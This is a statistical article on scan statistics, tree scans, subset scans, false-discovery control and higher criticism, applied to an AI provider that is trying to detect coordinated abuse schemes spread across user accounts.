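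Neill also calculated how many extra cases each score needed to detect 90% of outbreaks. In the two low-count series, Kulldorff's score always needed more cases, and substantially more once over a third of the ZIP codes were affected. In the two high-count series, it needed fewer until about two-thirds of the ZIP codes were affected.

An outbreak can also raise the forecast it is compared with. For fever medicine, the expectation-based score caught 99.4% of large outbreaks with the plain 28-day average but only 82.5% when Neill adjusted the average using the county's counts from the past week. He warns that such an adjustment may include outbreak cases in the expected count, which would hide the increase. A scheme that continues for several weeks could raise a provider's forecasts in the same way.

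The results come from a single county, and three of the four data sets are shop sales from the same period, whose daily totals rose and fell together. The smaller differences between methods may therefore not hold elsewhere. The poor results for large outbreaks should still generalise, because they follow directly from how Kulldorff's score works.

### Simulated weeks and real ones

The fifth step works only if the simulated weeks vary as much as real ones. Neill checked this by applying each method to the original data with no added outbreaks, using 100 simulated data sets for each day. At a cut-off of p = 0.05, about 5% of days should have produced a false alarm. The two Poisson-based scores came close for emergency visits, at 5% to 7%, but they gave false alarms on 11% to 57% of days for the three sales series, because the simulations left out much of the real variation.

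A stricter cut-off doesn't necessarily solve this. With 100 simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. Many ordinary days reached it, so p-values could not separate them from days with a real outbreak. For cough and cold remedies, the expectation-based score with a plain 28-day average took 6.4 days to detect a medium outbreak when Neill used simulated p-values. It took 4.2 days when he set a threshold directly on the score. Increasing the number of simulations to 1,000 cut the 6.4 days only to 6.2.

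Neill also tried fitting a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for maxima, to the simulated scores, which can give p-values far below 1/101. Detection times then returned to about what they were without simulation, so the extra computing gained little. He recommends setting the threshold from the highest scores on past days, ideally over at least a full year. A threshold taken from one type of data can be useless for another. To give one false alarm a month, the same expectation-based method needed a threshold of 6.7 for emergency visits and 68.6 for cough and cold remedies.

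An AI provider may not have enough history for this. A year of weekly data gives only 52 maxima, so a threshold that allows a false alarm one week in twenty depends on the two or three highest weeks. Past schemes that went undetected would also raise the threshold. A provider with a short record could instead simulate data from a model that includes the shared swings and bursts in its own data.

Another option is permutation, which shuffles real data instead of drawing new data from a model. *Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration* (Duwage and Wu, 2026) presents a scan for DNA sequencing data. In the paper's simulations, permutation kept false alarms close to the intended rate. A formula for the distribution of the maximum was accurate for smaller windows.

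### Why the largest score favours small windows

Even with perfect simulations, using a single threshold for every window makes large schemes harder to detect. In a series of n observations with bell-curve noise, let T be the total in a window, measured in standard deviations above its average. Because the windows of length w act as only about n/w separate tests, their highest T is roughly √(2 ln(n/w)) by chance, as Walther explains. For 10,000 observations, that is 4.29 standard deviations for a single observation, 3.03 for windows of 100, and 2.15 for windows of 1,000. The overall maximum nearly always comes from the smallest windows, so they determine the threshold, which is then much too high for larger windows.

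The same thing would happen in the running example if the provider used one score threshold at all levels. The organisation alert would then need a score of 11.7 instead of 5.5. Its threshold would rise from 468 events to 501, and its chance of detecting the scheme would fall from 35% to about 2%.

One solution is to subtract √(2 ln(n/w)) from each T before taking the maximum. Dümbgen and Spokoiny introduced a penalty of this kind in 2001. It gives each window size its own critical value, the threshold that T must pass. To keep the overall false alarm rate the same, lower thresholds for large windows require higher ones for small windows. But in a long series, the highest score for each window size usually stays close to its typical value, so in theory a very small increase for small windows is enough to offset a large reduction for large ones.

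Another solution is the average likelihood ratio, which uses all the windows instead of only the best one. Chan and Walther average e^(T²/2) over every window. A long signal affects this average more than a short one because it raises T in many more overlapping windows. To correct this, they also tested a "condensed" average over a much smaller selection of windows, with fewer of the long ones.

The table adds these methods to Chan and Walther's simulation from the previous section, in which every signal had a strength of 4 standard deviations. The false alarm rate was 5%.

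| Share of the series with the signal | Largest score | Largest score with penalty | Average over all windows | Condensed average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 38% | 37% | 28% | 36% |
| 10% | 43% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% | 91% | 91% |

When Chan and Walther chose the signal's length at random, the uncorrected maximum needed a signal almost twice as strong to match the other methods. The average does have a practical drawback. It combines all the windows into one number, so after an alert the provider still has to find out which accounts or hours are responsible.

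### What optimal detection means in practice

Theory sets a limit on how faint a signal any method can detect reliably. Suppose the signal raises the mean of w neighbouring observations by μ standard deviations each. According to Chan and Walther, reliable detection in a very long series requires

μ√w ≥ √(2 ln(n/w)) + b

where b is a margin that grows without limit as n increases, but can do so as slowly as one likes. The left side is the signal strength. The penalised maximum and the condensed average can both detect signals of any length that satisfy this condition, and no test can do noticeably better. The same limit applies even if the analyst knows the signal's length in advance, so searching over all lengths has no lasting cost. The uncorrected maximum needs about √(2 ln n) for every length, which is optimal only for the shortest signals.

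Real data sets are too small for this guarantee to settle which method to use. With 1,000 observations, a single observation has to reach 4.14 standard deviations to trigger an alert under the uncorrected maximum, but 5.09 under the Dümbgen–Spokoiny penalty. Walther and Perry compare this increase with the effect of a longer series. The uncorrected threshold is 4.71 for 10,000 observations and 5.21 for 100,000, so the penalty raises the threshold for the shortest signals as much as making the series between 10 and 100 times as long would.

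The theory is too imprecise to show this loss. Walther and Perry prove that, for short signals, if a set of thresholds for the uncorrected maximum gives reliable detection as n grows, it still does after any fixed amount is added to the thresholds. Raising every threshold by 100 standard deviations would therefore preserve the guarantee, even though it would make the monitor useless.

They propose three methods that give up some power to detect the longest signals. The first multiplies n/w in the penalty by (1 + ln w)², which leaves the penalty unchanged for the shortest windows and raises it for long ones. The second, the blocked scan, groups windows by length and divides the permitted error among the groups, giving the largest share to the shortest windows. The third divides the error in the same way but applies a Bonferroni correction to a reduced set of windows. They measured the weakest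 signal that each method could detect 80% of the time with a 10% false alarm rate. The table converts their results for 10,000 observations into signal strength and omits the blocked scan, which performed about as well as the modified penalty.

| Method | Signal length 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected maximum | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Dümbgen–Spokoiny penalty | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
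| Modified penalty | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Weighted Bonferroni | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The modified penalty is a good choice for a provider with no idea how large a scheme might be. It does about as well as the uncorrected maximum on the shortest signals and clearly better on long ones. The Bonferroni version does slightly worse than the modified penalty on short signals, but needs no simulation to set its thresholds.

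Both penalties assume bell-curve noise. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) warns that the Dümbgen–Spokoiny method does not keep to its intended false alarm rate under other noise distributions, and suggests multiplying scores by a weight that depends on window size instead of subtracting a penalty. For Poisson counts, Walther and Perry recommend replacing T with √(2F), where F is the expectation-based score, because large values of √(2F) are about as rare as they would be under a bell curve.

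The conversion works well in the running example. The account threshold of 16 events is 6 standard deviations above average, but its √(2F) is 4.5, close to the bell-curve threshold of 4.42 for 10,000 tests. For the organisation threshold, √(2F) is 3.31 and the bell-curve value is 3.29. The provider can therefore use √(2F) to compare small and large groups on almost the same scale. The conversion does not correct for bursts or shared swings, so the forecast or the simulation has to include them.

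### Accounts have no map

All these methods need a list of windows, which can come from a map or a calendar. A circle centred on one location can include its nearest neighbour, its two nearest and so on, so 10,000 locations give at most 100 million different circles, far fewer than the possible sets of 20 locations. These circles are enough for many outbreaks because people who live near each other often share a water supply, a school or an infection. A circle that doesn't match the outbreak exactly also works, since it usually overlaps much of the affected area. Neill, for example, planted circular outbreaks and searched for them with rectangles.

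A provider can arrange accounts by sign-up date, payment details or the subjects of their requests, and the arrangement determines which accounts are neighbours. Suppose it lines up all 10,000 accounts by sign-up date and scans the line. If the scheme's 20 accounts fall within a run of 25 sign-ups, the best window has a signal strength of 6.0, close to the 6.7 of the true group. If their sign-up dates are scattered at random, a window containing all 20 will typically span about 9,000 accounts and have a strength of only about 0.3, the same as the platform total.

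A schemer who knows that the provider scans by sign-up date can open one account a week to avoid forming a cluster, whereas the people in a disease outbreak don't choose their addresses with that aim.

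## Searching hierarchies, subsets and account-by-activity tables

Accounts don't come with a map, but a provider's records organise them in other ways, such as a hierarchy of organisations, accounts and sessions, or a table of accounts by type of activity. A provider can scan either one directly. It can also search every possible subset of accounts in a fraction of a second, although most of those subsets are not worth searching.

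### Testing every branch of a tree

Martin Kulldorff and co-authors extended the scan statistic to hierarchies in *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003). They used US death records to look for occupations with a high risk of silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. Occupations form a tree in which broad groups split into narrower ones, and the affected group could be at any level.

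Drug-safety researchers do the same with diagnoses. In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, the groups range from a single condition, such as a paralysed bowel, to all diseases of the digestive system. The analyst scores each branch by comparing it with the rest of the tree. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives the score for a branch G as

LR(G) = c_G ln(c_G/x_G) + (C − c_G) ln((C − c_G)/(X − x_G))

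Here c_G is the number of events on the branch and C is the number on the whole tree. The comparison totals x_G and X could be the numbers of events that a provider expects from ordinary use. The formula and the remaining steps match Kulldorff's scan for maps, except that the score omits the last term, which is the same for every branch.

Suppose the provider in the running example also records sessions, and each account has ten sessions a week, with an average of 0.4 flagged events per session. The tree then has 110,101 groups to test. A threshold of 11 on the expectation-based score keeps the weekly chance of any false alarm below 5%. A session reaches the threshold with 7 flagged events, an account with 17 and an organisation with 498.

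Adding 100,000 sessions to the search therefore raises the account threshold only from 16 events to 17. Sharing a threshold with so many small groups affects the organisation alert much more, reducing its chance of catching the scheme from 35% to about 3%. If the provider instead gives each of the four levels a quarter of the permitted error, that chance is about 22%.

Extra levels add few tests. If every branching point has at least two branches, a tree with 10,000 accounts at its tips has at most 19,999 groups, however many levels it has.

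### A search for vaccine side effects

*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* reviews 44 studies, including 16 applications to vaccines and 10 to drugs. One vaccine study, *Sequential Data-Mining for Adverse Events after Recombinant Herpes Zoster Vaccination* (2022), covered 999,876 doses of a shingles vaccine. Without listing suspected side effects in advance, the study compared events in the first 28 days after vaccination with events in the next 28. It analyzed the data five times, with a correction for repeated testing.

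The only significant alerts were for unspecified adverse effects or complications of immunisation. The smallest excess was 2 cases per 100,000 vaccinations, which would be about 20 cases in the full data set. Such scans test hundreds or thousands of groups, according to *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*. This vaccine study therefore shows that a broad search can detect a small excess without producing many alerts, but the alerts did not identify a specific illness. The Sentinel Initiative, a US drug-safety programme, treats tree-scan alerts as early warnings that researchers must check with other methods.

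Comparing each person with themselves also has the advantage of adjusting for any characteristic that stays constant over time, according to *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety*, a study of elderly cancer patients. On an AI platform, a security firm with many flags every week would not stand out in such a comparison, but neither would a scheme that ran at the same rate in both periods.

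A tree scan needs a hierarchy that keeps the scheme's accounts together. It won't test 20 accounts from an organisation of 100 as a group unless they share a branch, such as a team. If the accounts belong to two organisations, the smallest branch that contains them all may be the whole platform.

The hierarchy can be based on similarity instead of contracts. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* describes a scan in New York City that arranges germs by how closely their genomes are related. A provider could build a tree from similarities between accounts' requests, as long as it didn't use the flag counts it was about to test. Such a tree could group accounts from different organisations, but it would miss a scheme whose accounts did unrelated work.

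### Error control at several levels at once

A provider may want to limit the false discovery rate among accounts and among organisations at the same time. Running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately at each level could produce two lists of alerts that contradict each other. *The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) illustrates this with 20 tests in four groups and a permitted false discovery rate of 20%. The table uses the same layout with different numbers.

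| Organisation | P-values of its five accounts | Simes p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.001, 0.004, 0.02, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.003, 0.02, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.05, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.25 |

The Simes p-value combines a group's p-values into one. For five accounts, the analyst sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, multiplies the first by 5/1, the second by 5/2 and so on, and takes the lowest result.

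The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects three accounts in A, two in B and one in D. When applied to the organisations, it selects A, B and C. The reviewer then has an alert for organisation C with no flagged account to examine, and an alert for an account in organisation D, which was not selected. The provider could drop both alerts, but it would lose the guarantee, because removing alerts can increase the proportion of false alerts among those that remain.

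The p-filter chooses the two thresholds together:

1. Set both thresholds to the permitted rate, here 0.2.
2. List an account only if its own p-value and its organisation's Simes p-value are both within their thresholds. List an organisation only if at least one of its accounts is on the list.
3. Lower the account threshold to the highest value T for which 20T is no more than 20% of the number of listed accounts. (If all 20 accounts were innocent, about 20T of them would have p-values below T.)
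4. Do the same for organisations, using 4T because there are four of them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until neither threshold changes.

In this example, the account threshold falls to 0.05 and the organisation threshold to 0.10, and another round changes nothing. The final list has three accounts in A and two in B. With 10,000 accounts and 100 organisations, the procedure would need at most 10,101 rounds.

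The false discovery rate stays within its limit at every layer. The layers don't have to be nested, so a provider could group the same accounts both by organisation and by country of payment. The guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Procedures that look inside a group only if the group as a whole is significant can instead limit the average share of false alerts within the groups they examine.

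The p-filter never lists more accounts than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would at the same permitted rate, and it often lists fewer. Barber and Ramdas compared the two methods in a simulated grid of 100 × 100 tests. The real effects filled two blocks of 15 × 15 cells, plus 15 isolated cells that shared no row or column with another real effect. The methods had similar power overall, but the p-filter missed many more of the isolated cells. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selected many rows and columns with no real effects, while the p-filter kept the false discovery rate within its limits for cells, rows and columns.

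On the example platform, the p-filter would list one of the scheme's 20 accounts in well under 1% of weeks, because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure rarely finds them either. A typical scheme account has 7 flagged events and a p-value of 0.11. The Simes p-value can't compensate for these weak signals, because it depends on unusually low p-values among the accounts and does not add up their events. The p-filter therefore helps keep alert lists accurate but does not remedy fragmentation.

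### Finding the best of all subsets

*Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) proves that a computer can find the highest-scoring subset of n locations by scoring only n subsets. The same method works for accounts. The provider ranks them by the ratio of observed to expected events, then scores the top account, the top two, the top three and so on. One of these groups has the highest score of all 2^n possible subsets.

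The reason is easiest to see when every account has the same expected count. All groups of a given size then have the same expected total, so the best group of each size is the one with the busiest accounts, and only that group needs to be checked.

When expected counts differ, a group may include one account but leave out another with a higher ratio. Neill shows that the provider can then make at least one of two changes without lowering the score: removing the first account or adding the second. Repeating this step eventually produces one of the ranked groups. The proof works for scores that rise with the observed total and are convex in the observed and expected totals, including the expectation-based Poisson score and Kulldorff's score.

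The ranking gives the best group overall but not always the best group of each size. In one of Neill's examples, one location has 10 events where 1 is expected, and another has 100 where 50 are expected. The first has the higher ratio but scores 14.0, compared with 19.3 for the second. Together they score 25.6, the maximum.

Neill's data covered 97 ZIP codes, which have about 1.6 × 10²⁹ subsets. He estimated that checking them all for one day of data would take more than 10²⁰ years. The ranked search took about 0.04 seconds.

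### Why the faster search still misses the scheme

A fast search still finds the highest score among an enormous number of subsets, so that score is high even in an ordinary week. On the example platform, the highest-scoring subset would consist of roughly the 2,150 accounts with six or more flagged events. Its score would average about 1,860, with a standard deviation of about 46, and the scheme would raise it by only about 17. At a 5% false alarm rate, the provider would catch the scheme about 10% of the time, hardly more often than by monitoring the platform total.

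Neill found a similar problem in real data. He added 2,000 simulated two-week outbreaks to records of emergency visits in Allegheny County and set each method to give one false alarm a month. The outbreaks had ten shapes, some compact and others long or irregular. For each location, the local search in the table considered every subset of the group containing that location and its nine nearest neighbours.

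| Search | Outbreaks detected | Average days to detect | Overlap with the true area on the last day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circles | 79.3% | 9.43 | 50.4% |
| All subsets | 70.8% | 10.25 | 32.0% |
| Local subsets | over 90% | 7.60 | 51.1% |

(Neill counted a missed outbreak as 14 days. His overlap measure divides the area that the true and reported regions share by the area that either covers, with each place weighted by its usual number of cases.)

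Searching every subset did worse than searching circles, even though the subsets included every circle. The local search did better than either because it could fit irregular shapes without considering combinations of distant places. Neill tried 12 neighbourhood sizes, and the table shows the one that detected outbreaks fastest. But every size he tried from 5 to 45 locations detected outbreaks sooner than circles did, so the advantage doesn't depend on choosing exactly the right size.

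A provider can treat each organisation as a neighbourhood and search only for subsets within it. The best score in an organisation would average about 19 in an ordinary week and about 36 with the scheme. To keep false alarms across all 100 organisations to one week in twenty, the threshold would have to be about 37. The provider would then catch the scheme roughly 40% of the time, slightly more often than with organisation totals. The alert would also be more useful because it would list about 32 accounts, about 15 of them part of the scheme.

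The earlier Bonferroni calculation, which would require a score of about 52, did not account for the overlap between subsets and so suggested that such a search would fail.

*Statistically-Robust Clustering Techniques for Mapping Spatial Hotspots* (2021), a survey, says a key limitation of the fast search is its lack of spatial contiguity. Contracts or payment links have to take the place of distance when the search is over accounts. A provider could also use a softer constraint, as in *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning* (Speakman, Somanchi and colleagues, 2015), which adjusts the score for how likely each element was to be affected and keeps the search fast and exact.

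The local search still misses a scheme with one account in each of 20 organisations, and one whose requests are suspicious only in combination.

### Blocks of accounts and activities

A provider can also look for blocks in a table with one row per account and one column per kind of activity. The rows and columns of a block need not be adjacent.

If there are only eight kinds, as in the earlier example, the provider can search exhaustively for the highest-scoring block. For each of the 255 ways to choose at least one kind, the provider adds up the chosen columns and runs the fast subset scan on the accounts. Every additional kind doubles the work, so an exhaustive search is impractical for a table with hundreds of columns.

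Neill, McFowland and Zheng (2012), in *Fast subset scan for multivariate event detection*, developed versions of the scan for large numbers of both locations and data streams. A common way to search large tables is to alternate between rows and columns. The computer starts with some accounts, finds the best kinds of activity for them, then finds the best accounts for those kinds, and repeats these steps until the selection stops changing. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) applies this method to a table of images and the internal units of a neural network, using the fast ranking at each step.

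The alternating search can stop at a block that no change to the rows alone or the columns alone would improve, even though a better block exists elsewhere. *A Multiscale Scan Statistic for Adaptive Submatrix Localization* therefore repeats the search from many random starting points. (Finding the best block of a given size exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large table.)

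The same paper uses a penalty to compare blocks of different sizes. For a table of M rows and N columns, let T be the total in a block of m rows and n columns, measured in standard deviations above its average. The scan looks for the block with the highest value of

T − √(2 ln[MN · C(M, m) · C(N, n)])

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m rows from M. The penalty is larger for sizes with more possible blocks.

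In the running example, the scheme's 20 accounts have a signal strength of 13.4 in the two kinds of activity it uses. There are only 28 pairs of kinds, so choosing among them adds much less to the penalty than choosing among accounts does. The penalty is 17.7 when the 20 accounts are chosen from the whole platform, so the scheme's block scores below zero. The penalty falls to 10.7 when they are chosen from one organisation, and the block scores 2.7.

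That last result is too optimistic because it relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when each cell in the table averages only half a benign event. The √(2F) conversion for Poisson counts gives the block a strength of 10.1, just below the penalty. The activity data bring the scheme close to the detection limit inside one organisation, but a search of the whole platform would still miss it by a wide margin.

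### How strong a block has to be

Finding exactly the right accounts and activities is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *A Multiscale Scan Statistic for Adaptive Submatrix Localization* proves that its scan can find them exactly in a large table if the signal in each cell is strong enough. The scheme's accounts have to stand out from other accounts when the analyst counts only the right kinds of activity, and those kinds of activity have to stand out from others when the analyst counts only the scheme's accounts. The block formed by these accounts and activities also has to stand out from the many other blocks of the same size.

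The proof requires a signal about 4.3 times as strong as the strictest of these conditions would suggest. A method given the block's size in advance would need a signal of the same order of magnitude, so not knowing the size raises the required strength by at most a constant factor.

In simulations, both of the paper's search methods recovered the exact block once the signal was strong enough. One set of tables had 1,000 rows and 1,200 columns, with a 170 × 140 block, and the other had 4,000 rows and 500 columns, with a 70 × 250 block. The alternating search was weaker on faint signals in the second set, partly because it stopped at the wrong block. A platform table with 10,000 accounts and eight kinds of activity is far more lopsided than either. The paper's proof doesn't cover such a table because it assumes that the block's longer side is small compared with the table's shorter side.

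Block scans also work poorly when the accounts in a scheme do different jobs. If each of the 20 accounts produces only one kind of flagged event, but together they cover all eight kinds, the smallest block that contains the whole scheme again has a signal strength of 6.7.

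## Schemes spread over accounts with no known link

Suppose the scheme's 20 accounts belong to 20 different organisations and share no payment card, sign-up date or subject matter. Each organisation gains only three flagged events, so the organisation alert is useless. The provider would catch the scheme about 94% of the time if it knew which accounts' flagged events to add up, but nothing in its records links these 20. It can still check whether the counts across all 10,000 accounts together look like ordinary use.

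### Sum, maximum and higher criticism

Two of the earlier alerts don't depend on how the accounts are grouped. The platform total is a sum test, which counts every extra event wherever it falls, so it works best when a scheme touches many accounts. The account alert is a maximum test, which depends only on the busiest account, so it suits a scheme that puts a lot of activity into a few accounts. Their chances of catching the scattered scheme are still 9% and 0.55%, respectively.

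Some schemes involve too few accounts to noticeably change the sum across all accounts, and use each one too lightly for any single account to look extreme. They may still produce more moderately busy accounts than expected. Higher criticism is a statistical test for that excess.

The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed comparing the share of significant results with the share that chance predicts, and measuring the gap in standard deviations. The psychologist's score is −0.43. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, tried every significance level up to a chosen limit instead of only 5%, and kept the largest score. With n p-values sorted from smallest to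 largest, and a limit of one half, the statistic is

HC = max over i ≤ n/2 of √n · (i/n − p_(i)) / √(p_(i) · (1 − p_(i)))

Here i/n is the share of p-values at or below p_(i), and p_(i) is the share that chance would put there.

The table shows the eight smallest p-values from an invented example of 20 accounts. The other 12 are spread fairly evenly between 0.22 and 0.98.

| Rank (i) | P-value | Share at or below it | Score |
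| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.007 | 5% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 10% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 15% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 20% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 25% | 5.3 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 30% | 5.5 |
| 7 | 0.055 | 35% | 5.8 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 40% | 2.9 |

The Bonferroni limit for 20 tests is 0.0025, and no account has a p-value that low. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% also selects none. The higher criticism statistic is 5.8, because seven accounts have p-values of 0.055 or less, when about one would be expected by chance.

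Chance alone would produce a score at least that high in about 3% of such lists, nearly always because the smallest p-value happened to be tiny. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a version that ignores p-values of 1/n (0.05 here) or less. The list still scores 5.8, but chance would now match that in only about one in 10,000 lists. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports that with 5,000 to 25,000 tests, this version lowers the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate from about 4.7 to 3.2, and for a 1% rate from about 10 to 4.

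### Which test suits which scheme

On the example platform, flagged events are counted in whole numbers, so the modified version uses only nine cut-offs, from "at least 5 events" to "at least 13". A threshold of about 2.6 limits false alarms to one week in twenty. The table shows how many accounts a scattered scheme must use before each test has a 50% chance of catching it. The figures for higher criticism are approximate.

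| Scheme events in each account | Platform total | Higher criticism | Account alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 330 | 500 | Never, even with all 10,000 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 55 | 25 | 85 |
| 10 | 33 | 6 | 3 |

The sum is best in the top row and the account alert is best in the bottom row. Higher criticism is clearly ahead only in the third row, but it is never far behind the better of the other two. That makes it useful to a provider that doesn't know what kind of scheme to expect.

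*The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2015) found a similar pattern in simulations with 10,000 Poisson counts. Higher criticism clearly did better when about 40 of the counts departed from their usual averages, while the maximum did better when only about six did. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) reports the same pattern for regression, where the analyst wants to know whether any of a large number of variables affects an outcome.

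### The detection boundary

How faint can a scattered scheme be before every test fails? Yuri Ingster worked this out in the 1990s, and Jiashun Jin later reached the same answer independently. Their model has n accounts whose counts follow a bell curve. A scheme affects n^(1−β) of them, so a larger β means a rarer scheme, and it raises each by √(2r ln n) standard deviations, so a larger r means a stronger one. As n grows, reliable detection is possible only if r exceeds

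- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1−β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Above this boundary, some test has a false alarm rate and a miss rate that both shrink towards zero. Below it, no test does much better than guessing. (A β below 1/2 means that the scheme affects more than √n accounts, or 100 on the example platform. There the sum test is the best choice.)

The boundary comes from looking for the most informative cut-off. Suppose the provider counts the accounts that are at least √(2q ln n) standard deviations above average. Leaving out factors that change slowly with n, about n^(1−q) innocent accounts pass, and that number varies by about n^((1−q)/2). If the cut-off is above the scheme's shift, about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) of its accounts pass as well. Dividing the second quantity into the third gives the scheme's score at this cut-off, which is n raised to the power

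(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

A positive power means that the score grows without limit. The power is highest at q = 4r, where it equals r − (β − 1/2), which gives the first line of the boundary. The best cut-off is therefore twice the scheme's shift. Few of the scheme's accounts get that far, but an even smaller share of innocent accounts do. When r is above 1/4, twice the shift would lie beyond almost every innocent account, so the best choice is q = 1, close to the highest innocent count, which gives the second line.

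Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism detects everything above the boundary without requiring β or r as inputs. The maximum test does so only when β is at least 3/4, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has the same limits. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of all the p-values, fails for any β above 1/2 when the shifts are this small. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is less clear whether higher criticism does as well when each account has several measurements, such as one count per kind of activity.

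### Twenty accounts out of 10,000

For 20 accounts out of 10,000, β is 1 − ln 20/ln 10,000, or about 0.675. The boundary for r is then 0.175, which corresponds to a shift of √(2 × 0.175 × 9.21), or about 1.79 standard deviations. The scheme shifts its accounts by only 1.5 standard deviations, so in theory no test that ignores links between accounts can reliably detect it.

This is only a guide, since the theory describes what happens as n grows without limit and assumes bell-curve counts. Arias-Castro and Wang show that the same boundary holds for Poisson counts if the average count is much larger than ln n, which is 9.2 here. If the average is much smaller, a different boundary applies, and a Bonferroni correction is enough to reach it. The example's average of 4 doesn't fit either case well. The low-count formula would put the boundary at an average of 4^(1−β) · 9.2^β = 7.02 events per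 affected account, almost exactly the scheme's average of 7.

An exact limit for a platform of this size settles the matter. Let L be the probability of the week's counts if a scheme is hidden in 20 accounts chosen at random, divided by their probability if there is no scheme. For any test with a false alarm rate of α, the power, averaged over all the places where the scheme might be, is at most

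α + √(α(1 − α) · Var(L))

where Var(L) is the variance of L in ordinary weeks. (Arias-Castro and Wang use the same variance in their proofs.) For the scheme, Var(L) is about 0.15, so with a 5% false alarm rate no test can catch it more than about 13% of the time. If the number of scheme events per account varies as a Poisson count with a mean of 3, the limit is 19%. The platform total, at 9%, is already close to the best that anyone could do.

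Higher criticism doesn't help either. Its best cut-offs for this scheme are 7 and 8 events. About 511 accounts reach 8 events in an ordinary week, with a standard deviation of 22, and the scheme adds about six more. The average score is therefore 0.29, and the alert threshold is 2.6.

The exact limit also shows that the boundary is too optimistic at this size. No test could catch a scheme that adds three events to each of about 33 accounts more than 20% of the time, although the bell-curve theory predicts that such a scheme should start to be detectable. With 20 accounts, the limit stays below 40% even at five extra events per account. Higher criticism has an even chance of catching the scheme at between six and seven extra events per account, a shift of slightly more than 3 standard deviations instead of the 1.79 that the theory predicts.

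Donoho and Jin warn that detection close to the boundary can require an enormous number of tests. In their example of schemes that affect √n of the units, the expected score at the best cut-off rises from 2.8 for a million tests to 6.1 for ten billion when r = 0.1. When r = 0.05, which is also above the boundary, the score is still only 2.3 for ten billion tests, below the 2.5 they give as the statistic's typical size when nothing is wrong. The method works well farther from the boundary. In their 2015 review, higher criticism clearly separated data in which 1,000 of a million values were shifted by 2 standard deviations from data with no shifted values.

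### An alert without names

When higher criticism raises an alert, the provider learns that more accounts than expected are moderately busy, but not which of them belong to a scheme. Donoho and Jin distinguish schemes that a test can detect from stronger ones whose accounts it can also identify.

Suppose a scheme puts six events into each of 25 accounts, which gives about an even chance of an alert. The score is typically highest at a cut-off of around 12 events. About 15 accounts reach that cut-off, and five of them belong to the scheme. A reviewer could reasonably read all 15 but would miss the scheme's other 20 accounts. If the running example's scheme did set off an alert at a cut-off of 8 events, the list would have about 518 accounts, only seven of them from the scheme.

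An alert of this kind can justify further investigation, but not suspending anyone. The provider could search other records for something the busy accounts have in common, though finding such a link is a separate problem when people can open accounts under false identities.

### Small errors in 10,000 p-values

Higher criticism adds up slight departures across thousands of accounts, along with any slight mistakes in their p-values. If the variance of each account's count were 10% above its mean, instead of equal to it, the score would average about 4 in an ordinary week and the alert would go off nearly all the time. Even the quietest of the Seattle hospital series had a variance 30% above its mean. For the platform total, a 10% excess in each account's variance would raise the standard deviation by only 5%, if the accounts stayed independent.

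Swings in activity shared across accounts are as damaging here as they were for the platform total. In a week when every account is 5% busier, the score would be about 8.

A provider can calculate p-values from past data instead of a formula. Donoho and Jin report that Neill and Lingwall do this in disease surveillance, comparing each place's count with its own history. If d of T past counts were higher, the p-value is (d + 1)/(T + 1). With a year of weekly counts, the p-value can't go below 1/53, or about 1.9%. That is far too high for the account alert, which needs p-values around 0.000005, but higher criticism could still use cut-offs near 5%, where much of the evidence for a faint, scattered scheme lies.

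Permutation, which some scan statistics use, avoids the need for a formula. Stoepker, Castro and colleagues (2020) apply it to higher criticism in *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* by shuffling the values among all the streams and times. For a provider, each stream would be one account's daily counts. The false alarm rate is exact for any amount of data, and the test loses little power compared with a test that uses the true distribution. A week in which every account is 5% busier wouldn't matter, because the shuffled data would be busier too.

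The guarantee requires all values to be independent and to follow the same distribution when nothing is wrong, so a security firm's accounts would set off the alert every week. Stoepker and colleagues suggest first fitting a model of normal behaviour and then testing what the model doesn't explain, as they did with daily COVID-19 cases in Dutch municipalities. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) offers other tests for an unknown distribution, but they assume the distribution is symmetric, which isn't true of counts that average 4.

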